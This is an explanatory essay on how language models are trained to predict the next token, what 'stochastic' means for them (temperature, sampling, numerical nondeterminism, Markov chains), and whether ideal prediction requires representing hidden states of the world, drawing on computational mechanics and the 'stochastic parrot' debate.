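# Next-token prediction as a stochastic process, and whether it produces representations of the world

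## How a language model is trained, and what the dispute is about

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by picking one piece after another. Engineers build the program by training a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, on a collection of text that can run to trillions of words. Much of this training improves the network at a single task, predicting what comes next. Researchers disagree about whether the trained network contains only regularities among words or also some model of the people, places and events that the words are about.

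### Tokens and the training objective

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the splits need not follow meaning. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) show that a common tokenizer, the program that splits the text, cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, takes in "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) connect this inconsistency with the trouble language models can have with arithmetic. Many current systems also turn images and sound into tokens, but the dispute is sharpest over networks trained only on text.

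Predicting one token at a time is enough to cover whole texts, because the probability of a sequence always splits into a product. For three tokens:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for sentences, weather records and chess moves alike, however the sequence was produced. A network that supplies the factors on the right therefore assigns a probability to every possible text.

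The training objective for next-token prediction is to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to each token that came next. Take the text "Snow fell overnight", with each word as one token. Suppose the network gives "Snow" a probability of 1/32 as the opening, "fell" a probability of 1/8 after "Snow", and "overnight" a probability of 1/2 after "Snow fell". With logarithms to base 2, the three negative logarithms are 5, 3 and 1 bits, so the loss is 9/3 = 3 bits per token. The probability of the whole text is the product of the three probabilities, 1/512, and its negative logarithm is the same total of 9 bits. Lowering the loss on a text is therefore the same as raising the probability the network gives it.

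Suppose further training raises the probability of "fell" from 1/8 to 1/2. The loss drops to 7/3, about 2.3 bits. The drop is the same whether the network has stored the phrase "Snow fell" or has come to track something about weather, and much of the dispute arises from this.

Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are no better than chance. At each step, a program runs the network on some text, computes the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. Nobody programs in the grammar, the facts or the method of prediction.

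### What a transformer computes

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. A transformer converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, for every position in the text, an operation called attention computes weights for that position and each earlier one, and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. A second operation then transforms each vector separately. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector might start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features in later layers if "baseball" occurred earlier in the passage. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these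 scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

The numbers a network computes while processing an input are its activations. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its results. If a network contains anything like a record of what a passage is about, that record would have to appear in the activations.

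### Pretraining and post-training

In the first phase of training, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The resulting network is fluent but has, in Millière and Buckner's words, "no intrinsic preference for truthful, useful, or inoffensive language". In the next phase, post-training, developers train the network further on examples of instructions and good responses. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they collect human rankings of alternative answers, fit a second model to predict those rankings, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. More recently, they have added training for "reasoning" models, which produce many intermediate tokens before they answer. This training often rewards answers that a program can check.

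The chat systems of 2026 have gone through both pretraining and later training. They still emit tokens one at a time, but "trained to predict the next token" fully describes only their pretraining. Later training adjusts them to get higher ratings or to answer correctly more often. The dispute is still mostly about pretraining, because both sides start from next-token prediction.

### Two opposed inferences

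One side infers that a language model has no model of the world because it only predicts tokens, while the other infers that it must have one because it predicts text so well.

*AI and World Models* (2026) bluntly states the negative view that language models have patterns of words where people have facts. It attributes hallucination, the fluent production of false statements, to this lack of facts. Other critics summarize the view by calling the models "stochastic parrots". For the positive view, Millière and Buckner report a 2022 argument by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that text has causes, including what its author knew and wanted, and that a network that encodes those causes can predict the text more efficiently than one that stores the text itself. Similarly, someone continuing the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 does better by knowing the concept of a prime number than by memorizing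 the list. In April 2026, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* still described the disagreement as central to research on language processing.

Both inferences skip the computation between input and output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, therefore recasts the question as one about algorithms. A look-up table, which stores each input with its output, could compute any finite function that a system computes using representations. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses like an adult by retrieving prepared replies, and most philosophers deny that it would be intelligent. So good performance does not establish how a system produces its outputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make the same point with tic-tac-toe,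 arguing that a table of move sequences could predict every board position perfectly, but that calling it a model of the game would be unhelpful.

A complete look-up table for language would be impossibly large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ sequences of length 20, while a large network has perhaps 10¹² parameters. A table also has no answers beyond its entries, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give 13 × 12. Some propose instead that language models retrieve approximately, by sorting inputs into buckets according to shared features. Yetman illustrates this with a translation program that has never encountered "kitty" but groups it with "kitten" because the two words share pairs of letters, and so outputs the French *chaton*. He replies that such buckets are themselves learned representations of features of the input. That seems right, but the features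 in his example belong to spelling, not to cats. Since a network can have representations without representing anything beyond text, evidence against the look-up table is not yet evidence for a world model. Yetman himself stays neutral on whether language models represent the wider world.

### What counts as a representation

In machine learning, "representation" often means any activations, and in that sense every network has representations. A more demanding sense comes from the philosophy of cognitive science. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns this sense into three tests that an experimenter can run. The tests apply to a network divided at some layer, where the lower part produces activations and the upper part turns them into an output. They are meant to establish whether those activations represent some property of the input, such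 as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

The activations must carry information about the property. To test this, the experimenter trains a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the activations, and measures its cross-entropy loss on inputs it was not trained on. The mutual information between the property and the activations is the initial uncertainty about the property minus the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected loss is at least as large as the remaining uncertainty, so subtracting that loss from the initial uncertainty gives a lower bound on the mutual information. For example, if singular and plural are equally common, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

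This is the easiest test to pass. A powerful probe might compute the property from other information in the activations. This is one reason experimenters prefer linear probes, which can only take weighted sums. The property may also have been easy to read from the input itself. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur near each other already encode some relations roughly linearly, such as the one between a country and its capital. They count a world model as learned only if an equally simple function of the input could not have recovered it.

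The network must **use** the information. In an example from Yetman, a printed map of Toronto carries information about the ink in the factory that printed it, but people don't use that information to find their way. Harding's test is to remove the information from the activations, leave everything else in them unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a network continuing "The man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing the information about grammatical number brings both to 50%, the network was using it. If the output instead shifts to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the intervention has damaged something else. Leaving everything else unchanged is hard because the same activations carry information about many properties at once, and Harding treats it as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees.

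**Misrepresentation.** The activations must be capable of being wrong about the property, and their errors must be matched by errors in the output. Suppose that BERT, an older Google model, marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that its activations class "waltzes" as a verb. An experimenter can test this by changing that classification to "noun". If the probability of "grammatical" rises, the explanation passes the test. Activations that held no information about parts of speech could not have misclassified the word. The experimenter can also write in a false value and check whether the network makes the mistake that value implies.

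Yetman rejects misrepresentation as a criterion because an incorrect representation need not cause failure, and a correct one can cause failure in a system that uses it badly. For example, a map that shows only the highways correctly still serves a driver who stays on them. He asks instead that the internal state help cause behaviour that holds up under small changes of circumstance. His objection counts against the idea that misrepresentation alone explains errors. It does much less to weaken the evidence from testing for misrepresentation, because a planted falsehood that leads to exactly the corresponding mistake is hard to explain as a stray correlation. Harding offers the three criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

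### What counts as a world model

A world model is a set of representations that tracks the states of the source and how they change, rather than only word sequences. The source is whatever produced the training data, which is a known program in some experiments and, for ordinary text, people writing about the world. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) gives a similar definition, describing internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which the states change.

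Li and colleagues ask for less and state it more exactly. Let w be the state of the world, α the process that turns it into data, and f₁ the lower part of the network, which turns data into activations. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function g such that

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world. In their example w is a living room, α is a camera on a robot vacuum cleaner, and φ(w) is the robot's position on a floor plan. Reading the position off the network's activations has to give the same result as reading it off the room. Both g and φ must be simple, since otherwise any network would qualify. Nothing in the formula requires the network to simulate what happens next, so it captures the tracking of states and leaves out the rules of change.

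Li and colleagues' text example is a network that researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons indicated very accurately whether a review was favourable, so it passes the Information test. They describe the neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind, but they also note that later work has questioned how much the network relied on it for its predictions. It is therefore unclear whether the neuron passes the Use test.

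A world model can be partial. A network might track where the characters in a story are standing but have nothing comparable for how liquids behave. The term can also be too broad to be useful. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that every language model of the usual kind fits the formal scheme of a world model if the "state" is the text so far and each "action" appends a token. Nobody disputes that language models have world models in this sense, so the dispute is about whether they also represent states of something other than the text.

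### Understanding, reference and consciousness

The rest of this report is about whether language models represent the world. Whether they understand it is a further question. Gupta and Pruthi borrow a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter in which a network of falling dominoes tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one particular domino never falls. An observer could track every domino and predict each fall correctly without understanding why that one stays up, which is that 641 is prime. One could reply that the observer's model should include primality as a state. Gupta and Pruthi answer that a framework broadened to include such abstractions explains less and is harder to refute.

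Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. Some philosophers hold that a language model's "Toronto" refers to Toronto because the model inherits the word from people who use it for the city. Others think reference requires a closer connection with the world, or intentions that a language model may lack. An experimenter can find out whether activations track a property without settling this dispute, and Harding defines representation relative to a task to keep the two questions separate.

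Representation does not imply consciousness either. Yetman notes that the standard examples in cognitive science are states their owner is unaware of, such as the map in an animal's brain that it uses to find its way.

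## What the word "stochastic" says about a language model

In everyday use, "stochastic" is a scholarly word for "random" and often suggests carelessness or disorder. In probability theory it has a more exact meaning, which implies neither and applies to many things besides language models.

### Stochastic processes

A stochastic process is a sequence of random variables X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on with a joint probability distribution, which consistently assigns a probability to every possible run of values. A series of coin tosses is a stochastic process, and so is daily rainfall in Oslo as a meteorologist models it. Even a fully predictable sequence counts, such as a clock's alternating tick and tock, which has probability 1 while every other sequence has probability 0.

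When a language model generates text by sampling, a program draws one token at random from the network's probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again. By the product rule, the probabilities of the successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the whole output, so together they fix a distribution over every text the network could write. A language model sampled this way is therefore a stochastic process, whatever researchers find inside the network.

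The definition does not specify how the probabilities are produced. Weather services run a physical simulation of the atmosphere many times, with small random changes to the starting conditions, and count how often it rains. This process is stochastic, but the program contains an explicit model of pressure, temperature and wind. Block's imagined machine, which converses by retrieving prepared replies, can be fully deterministic and has no model of what it talks about. Concluding that a system has no model of the world because it is stochastic therefore requires a further premise.

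### From scores to a sampled token

Most systems add a setting called the temperature, T, which divides the network's scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The probability of token i with score zᵢ is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "rain", "snow" and "hail", with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 after "Tomorrow we expect". At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. They add up to 11.21, and dividing by that sum gives about 66%, 24% and 10%. At temperature 0.5 the scores double to 4.0, 2.0 and 0.2, and "rain" pulls away from the others.

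| Temperature | rain | snow | hail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 19% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The formula is undefined at temperature 0 because it would divide by zero. At that setting, software instead takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

To draw a token at any other temperature, a program lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks a number in that range. At temperature 1, "rain" covers 0 to 0.66 and "snow" covers 0.66 to 0.90, so the number 0.70 yields "snow". At temperature 0.5, the same number yields "rain". Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With k = 2 or p = 0.9, "hail" is removed, and "rain" and "snow"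 rise to 73% and 27%.

Temperature and sampling affect the output only after the network has computed its scores, so for a given context the activations and scores are the same at every temperature. If the network represents something about the weather at temperature 1, it represents the same thing at temperature 0, when the output involves no random draw. An operator can change how random the output is without changing the network, so the amount of randomness can't be evidence about what the network represents.

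### Where chance enters

Training also involves chance. The training program starts with random parameter values and usually shuffles the text. Some training methods also use dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Two runs on the same text therefore end with different parameters. The word "stochastic" in stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, refers to the random choice of examples at each step. But the parameters stay fixed after training.

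After training, the step from context to probabilities is a fixed function. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) goes through it operation by operation: matrix products, weighted sums, rescalings and a final projection onto the vocabulary, always in the same order. Software turns off dropout, a source of randomness in training, when the model is in use. In "mixture of experts" models, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, but the choice of sub-networks is itself calculated from the input and need not involve chance. A reasoning model's intermediate steps are tokens too, and they vary between runs because a program sampled them, not because the network chose a line of argument at random.

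Even the sampling is repeatable, because the "random" numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces an irregular-looking series from a starting value called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and gives both the same prompt and seed. The two copies should sample identical text if they run on an ordinary processor with matching software. Simulations in physics and finance also model chance, but anyone with the program and the seed can reproduce a particular run exactly.

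Users of commercial systems often get different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. The immediate cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The true sum of 1.0, 0.0016 and 0.0027 is 1.0043. Adding the two small numbers together first gives about 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1.0 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1.0. A network performs billions of additions, and the small discrepancies reach the scores.

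*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues, concludes that a model's answers vary from one run to the next because the load on the server varies (September 2025, in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab; quoted in Willison 2025). A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software groups its additions. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The paper disputes a popular explanation that the order of additions changes because the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order.

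Such differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues compared a pair of runs in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one, and "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other. Greedy decoding therefore chose different words, and the two answers diverged from there. The team tested four models under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, the standard deviation of accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in a 32-bit format. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the same errors shift the token probabilities themselves, so they can also change which token a program draws when it samples at higher temperatures.

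Engineers can remove this variation if they accept slower software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the serving program SGLang in which batch size no longer affects the result. With a fixed seed, this version repeats its output even above temperature 0. Its average slowdown is about 34%, compared with 61.5% for the original Thinking Machines code. The inconsistency that users notice is a property of the service, so it would be odd to use it to judge whether a network models the world.

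### Markov chains and n-gram models

A Markov chain is a stochastic process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Snakes and ladders is an example, because the odds for the next square depend on the current square and the die, not on how the player got there.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used Markov chains to imitate English in 1948. He picked a random word from a book, opened the book at another page, read until he found that word again, and wrote down the word after it. He then repeated the procedure with the new word. One result begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Each pair of neighbouring words is plausible, but the passage as a whole is incoherent.

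Shannon's procedure samples from a bigram model, the simplest useful case of an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. A program builds a bigram model by counting how often each word follows another. If "snow" occurs 200 times in the training text and "fell" follows it 40 times, the model gives "fell" a probability of 20% after "snow". This method fits the popular picture of a language model quite well, as it stores how often word sequences occurred and retrieves the numbers. After "The man with the children", a model that uses only the last two words will tend to give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the subject is "man". Using more words helps with such cases, but the table of possible sequences grows exponentially. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of five, nearly all of which never occur in any collection of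 text.

Large language models are Markov chains too, if the state is defined as the whole text in the model's context window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any model with a finite vocabulary and a finite limit on the number of tokens in the window. Each step appends a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one.

They illustrate the proof with a network small enough to write out in full. Its vocabulary is 0 and 1 and its window is three tokens, so it has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible states. From 01 it can move to 010 or 011. From 011, which fills the window, it can move to 110 or 111. They trained the network on a series of 40 digits in which the previous three digits determined the next. Then they gave it every possible context and recorded its outputs in a 14-by-14 table, which fully describes the network's behavior.

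For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 1,000 tokens, which is short by current standards, the table would need about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ rows. Zekri and colleagues compare the roughly 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions in GPT-3's chain with the 5 × 10¹¹ tokens in its training text. Almost every transition therefore starts from a context that never occurred in training. An n-gram model is a Markov chain whose table is filled in by counting, but a transformer's table is too large to write down, so the network has to compute the probabilities from the context. The interesting questions are about the function it uses to do this. The Markov property is compatible with a function that relies only on regularities among words and with one that computes where the characters in a story are.

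A Markov chain can have a large memory and perform complex computation. A laptop with a random number generator is a Markov chain, if the complete contents of its memory count as the state, and it can run a chess program or a flight simulator. People sometimes call language models "just Markov chains" to suggest short memory and simple lookup, but those are features of small n-gram models. The one restriction the description does imply is that text dropped from the context window can't affect what comes next unless an outside program puts it back.

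Zekri and colleagues also prove that the chain has a single stationary distribution, a set of long-run frequencies that it approaches from any starting text, so the influence of the prompt eventually fades. Their 14-state network took about 300 steps to reach this distribution at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2, but at temperature 0.2 it had not reached it after a million. They interpret the stationary distribution as a rough indication of what a model has grasped about language. That seems doubtful for models of realistic size. Their guarantee depends on the probability of the least likely move from one full window to another, and with 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible windows that probability can be at most about 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹. The guarantee therefore becomes informative only after more than 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ tokens, but users see only the first few thousand, where the prompt still matters.

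### Processes with hidden states

Some stochastic processes contain an unseen state of the world by definition. In a hidden Markov model, the Markov chain is unobserved, and its current state determines the probability of each visible symbol at each step.

Imagine a town where each day is wet or dry and the next day is the same with probability 0.9. A resident writes one word a day in a diary. On wet days the word is "umbrella" with probability 0.8 and "sunglasses" otherwise, and on dry days the two probabilities are swapped. The diary never mentions the weather. If wet and dry are equally likely at the start, a reader who knows these numbers should expect "umbrella" with a probability of 70% after "umbrella, umbrella", but only 54% after "sunglasses, umbrella". The last word is the same in both cases. The earlier word still matters because it is evidence about the weather, and the weather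 persists. (The probabilities that an ideal reader assigns to the hidden states are called the belief state.)

The diary is as stochastic as any chatbot's output, yet it depends on the town's actual weather. One way to generate such diaries is to track the weather with a handful of numbers. Another is to list all of the roughly one billion possible 30-day diaries with their probabilities and draw from the list, which gives the same probabilities without representing the weather at all. Both methods define the same stochastic process for those 30 days, so an observer who knew every output probability still could not tell which one was in use.

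### The "stochastic parrot" passage

The best-known use of "stochastic" in this dispute comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Most of the paper concerns the risks, such as the spread of prejudice, of training ever larger models on text that nobody has examined. The phrase "stochastic parrot" closes a passage on why readers take a model's output to be meaningful. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, "according to probabilistic information" about which forms go together and without reference to meaning.

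This sentence makes several claims, and only the one about probabilistic information follows from the model being stochastic. That claim is true of every language model, since they all assign probabilities to tokens.

"Haphazardly" is harder to defend. If it means that chance affects the output, it is true at temperature 1 and false under greedy decoding. If it means that the output lacks order, training works against it, because the loss falls only when the network gives higher probability to what people wrote next. Bender and colleagues themselves contrast transformers with n-gram models, which usually look back five words or fewer, and reproduce a GPT-3 text that stays on the subject of a Russian mercenary group through several questions and answers. They call this text only seemingly coherent because, they argue, human readers supply the coherence by imagining an author with beliefs and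 intentions. Readers do imagine such an author, but that doesn't explain how the program stayed on the subject, which can only be learned by examining the program.

A few lines earlier, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" denies that a language model's text is based on an intention to communicate, "any model of the world", or a model of what the reader is thinking. The reason given is that training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine is unable to do so. This is a reason to deny communicative intent, and perhaps a model of the reader, but it has little bearing on a model of the world. A weather simulation, for example, models the atmosphere without sharing thoughts with anyone.

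"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also offers a more relevant premise, that the training data consist only of linguistic form and so give no access to meaning. Bender had defended this premise earlier with a thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on an underwater cable. Whether form alone can carry enough information about the world is a serious question about what can be learned from text. The argument doesn't depend on sampling, so it would be equally strong against a model that always ran at temperature 0.

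Salvaggio (2026), an artist who writes about AI, gives a more sympathetic line-by-line reading of the passage. He takes it to describe what the text is based on, not everything the system contains. He thinks a language model may well have a model of "its own world", a closed system built from the way people write, but that this system does not reflect the current state of the actual world. When a chatbot looks up whether a train has left, it receives the answer as more text. He is less comfortable with the passage's denial of any model of the reader, because companies now tune their systems on human ratings of the answers.

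### Whether the denial can escape testing

Two of the authors returned to the phrase in 2026. In March, Mitchell published a post titled *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. The original sentence was indeed about language models, not AI in general, and a current chat product combines its language model with search, tools and other software. In May, Bender wrote that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an empirical hypothesis.

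Bender's point has some merit. She did not use the phrase "stochastic parrot" to predict test scores, so a model that passes a bar exam doesn't refute it. If "meaning" requires a speaker who intends to communicate, her denial that a model's output has meaning follows from a view of what communication is, and measuring the model's activations will not overturn it.

Descriptions can still be wrong. Someone could test the description "This bridge contains no steel" with a magnet. In 2021 Bender and colleagues also treated at least part of their position as something evidence could support. They wrote that language models do no actual language understanding, "as can be shown by careful manipulation of the test data", and cited work in which researchers removed misleading cues that the models had been exploiting. If such results can support the claim that models don't understand language, opposite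 results must be able to count against it.

The answer depends on what "any model of the world" means. If it means internal representations that track the state of the world and that the network uses to produce its text, then Harding's tests apply, and a network that passes them is a counterexample, however its tokens are drawn. If the point is instead that nobody produces the text with a belief about the world and an intention to report it, then experiments on activations have no bearing on that claim, but the claim also gives no reason to expect those experiments to fail to find such representations.

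## What the best next-token predictor has to keep track of

A program can predict the weather diary correctly by tracking the weather or by consulting a list of diaries, but not by remembering only the last word. The probabilities a predictor must output therefore limit what it can forget, but they don't determine its method. Computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction that came out of physics, specifies exactly what an ideal predictor must remember.

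### Causal states

Suppose someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. The A-coin gives A with probability 0.8, and the B-coin gives B with probability 0.8. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, works out the best prediction after AAB. The probability of this sequence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 with the A-coin and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 with the B-coin. The A-coin is therefore four times as likely to be the one picked, which gives it a probability of 0.8 and the B-coin 0.2. The probability that the next toss gives A is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

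An observer who had seen ABA, BAA or a single A would get the same result, because the result depends only on the number of As minus the number of Bs. Someone who has watched a million tosses can keep only that number and still predict as well as anyone could.

Computational mechanics applies the same idea to other sources. Two histories are equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible continuation, of any length. Each class of equivalent histories is called a causal state. The coin example has one causal state for each value of the difference. *What Is a Macrostate?* credits the theory to several groups of authors, including the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young in 1989.

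In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) prove the main theorems for stationary sources, whose probabilities do not change over time. The current causal state predicts the future as well as the whole history does. Among all groupings of histories that predict this well, the causal states need the least memory, and any other grouping that needs as little differs from them only on histories that have probability zero.

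A grouping that merges two causal states has to give the same prediction for histories with different futures. The best it can do is average the separate predictions, which leaves more uncertainty and makes it less accurate. A grouping that predicts as accurately as possible must therefore keep the causal states apart, though it may also divide them further, for example by recording the order of the coin tosses.

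The word "causal" is misleading here, because a causal state is a class of past sequences and need not match a cause in the world that produced them. Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use the word in the weakest sense available, Hume's, in which one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first. They weaken it further by replacing "always" with fixed probabilities.

### The rule for updating a belief state

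The choice of coin stays fixed, but most hidden states change, as the weather does. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source called Zero-One-Random, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then starts again. The hidden state is the position in this cycle, labelled S₀, S₁ or Sᵣ according to whether the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random bit comes next. An observer who starts reading at an arbitrary point sees only zeros and ones and has to infer the position from them.

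The observer's belief state, written η, is a list of three probabilities, one for each position. When a token x arrives, the new belief state η′ is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in hidden state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying η by this table gives, for each state, the probability that the source emits x and moves to that state. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up these probabilities, so the denominator is the probability the observer gave to x before seeing it. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

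Suppose the observer starts with probability 1/3 for each position and reads a 1. The source can't have been in S₀, which always emits 0. If it was in S₁, which always emits 1, it is now in Sᵣ, and this case has probability 1/3. If it was in Sᵣ, which emits 1 half the time, it is now in S₀, and this case has probability 1/6. The total is 1/2, and dividing by it gives probabilities of 1/3 for S₀, 0 for S₁ and 2/3 for Sᵣ. If a 0 follows, the same calculation gives 1/2 for S₀, 1/2 for S₁ and 0 for Sᵣ. The observer then knows the position after one more token, whether it is a 0 or a 1.

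The rule works only for an observer who already knows the tables. Shai and colleagues therefore distinguish learning how a source works from working out which state it is in now. Someone who knows that a source repeats "0, 1, random bit" but starts watching partway through still has to work out the current position in the pattern. In a language model, knowledge of how the source works would have to be in the parameters, and the current belief state in the activations.

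Histories that lead to the same belief state give the same probabilities for the whole future, so they belong to the same causal state. Histories in the same causal state can still lead to different belief states if the source has two hidden states that behave identically. Very different sources can also produce identical data.

### What the next-token probability leaves out

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes the step from a belief state to a prediction as multiplication by a fixed matrix. For Zero-One-Random, the probability that the next token is 0 is the probability of S₀ plus half the probability of Sᵣ. Different belief states can give the same answer, as three histories show:

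| History | S₀, S₁, Sᵣ | Next token is 0 | Token after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose an observer keeps only the next-token probability, 1/2, and then reads a 0. The correct probability of another 0 is 1/3 if no tokens came before that 0, zero if "10" came before it, and 1 if "01" did. The observer can't tell which is correct. It discarded the information that distinguishes these cases because that information didn't affect the previous prediction.

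The weather diary doesn't have this problem, because the probability of "umbrella" is 0.2 + 0.6b, where b is the probability that the coming day is wet. If the probability of "umbrella" is 0.7, b must be 5/6. So whether the next-token probabilities determine the belief state depends on the source.

Shalizi and Crutchfield describe how to find the causal states by grouping histories according to their probabilities for the next token, then splitting the groups by the next two tokens, then the next three, until nothing more splits. A reader of Zero-One-Random can be in seven belief states, which give only five different next-token probabilities, but looking two tokens ahead separates all seven. (Shalizi and Crutchfield's formal definition uses infinitely long histories, which leave only the three states of certainty, because the other four occur before the reader has seen three tokens.) They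 note that their minimality theorem applies only to predicting futures of every length. Someone who had to predict one token and then stop could group histories by next-token probabilities alone and remember less.

Next-token training scores predictions at every position in the text, so it can reward a predictor for keeping distinctions that the coarser grouping discards. Shai and colleagues argue that a distinction that doesn't affect the next token may affect a later one, and a predictor that has discarded it will then do worse. For example, a character in a novel may hide a letter behind a clock or under a floorboard. The next fifty pages might be the same either way, but the sentence in which the police find the letter would be different.

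### Sutskever's argument

In a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that a system which predicts tokens well must understand the "underlying reality" that produced them. He was responding to Patel's suggestion that a system trained to predict what people write could match people but not surpass them. Sutskever agreed that prediction is statistics, but said a system can compress those statistics only if it understands what creates them. Since people's words come from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, he argued, a good predictor could infer these too. He thought it might even guess how someone far more capable than anyone alive would behave.

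*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more concrete version. Its example is an online transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. If the answer is new, memorizing other texts doesn't help much. To predict it accurately, a system has to predict the thinking behind it, and so has to be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

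Shai and colleagues call Sutskever's intuition "natural, but not formal". The theory of causal states formalizes part of it. If a fact about the source affects future tokens, and the text so far contains evidence about that fact, a perfect predictor's probabilities must reflect the evidence. This partly removes the contrast between "statistics" and "what is behind the statistics". In the coin example, the statistic that a perfect predictor needs is the evidence about which coin is in use.

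The theory also shows that the argument is too strong, because a perfect predictor needs only the distinctions that affect the text. If two trains of thought would lead the professor to the same words now and later, the predictor can treat them as the same. It also needs only the probability of each answer, not the professor's actual thoughts, just as the best predictor of Zero-One-Random gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each when the next bit is random.

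Much of the argument depends on what "well" means. The theorems apply to a predictor whose probabilities are exactly right, whereas Sutskever was talking about systems that are merely good. Much of a physicist's answer is ordinary prose. A model could predict most of the tokens in "the pressure in the tank will rise" from grammar and vocabulary without knowing whether the pressure rises or falls. The physics matters only at the word "rise". So the website's conclusion is plausible for a system that reliably predicts the decisive words of novel answers, but a low average loss doesn't show that a system can do this.

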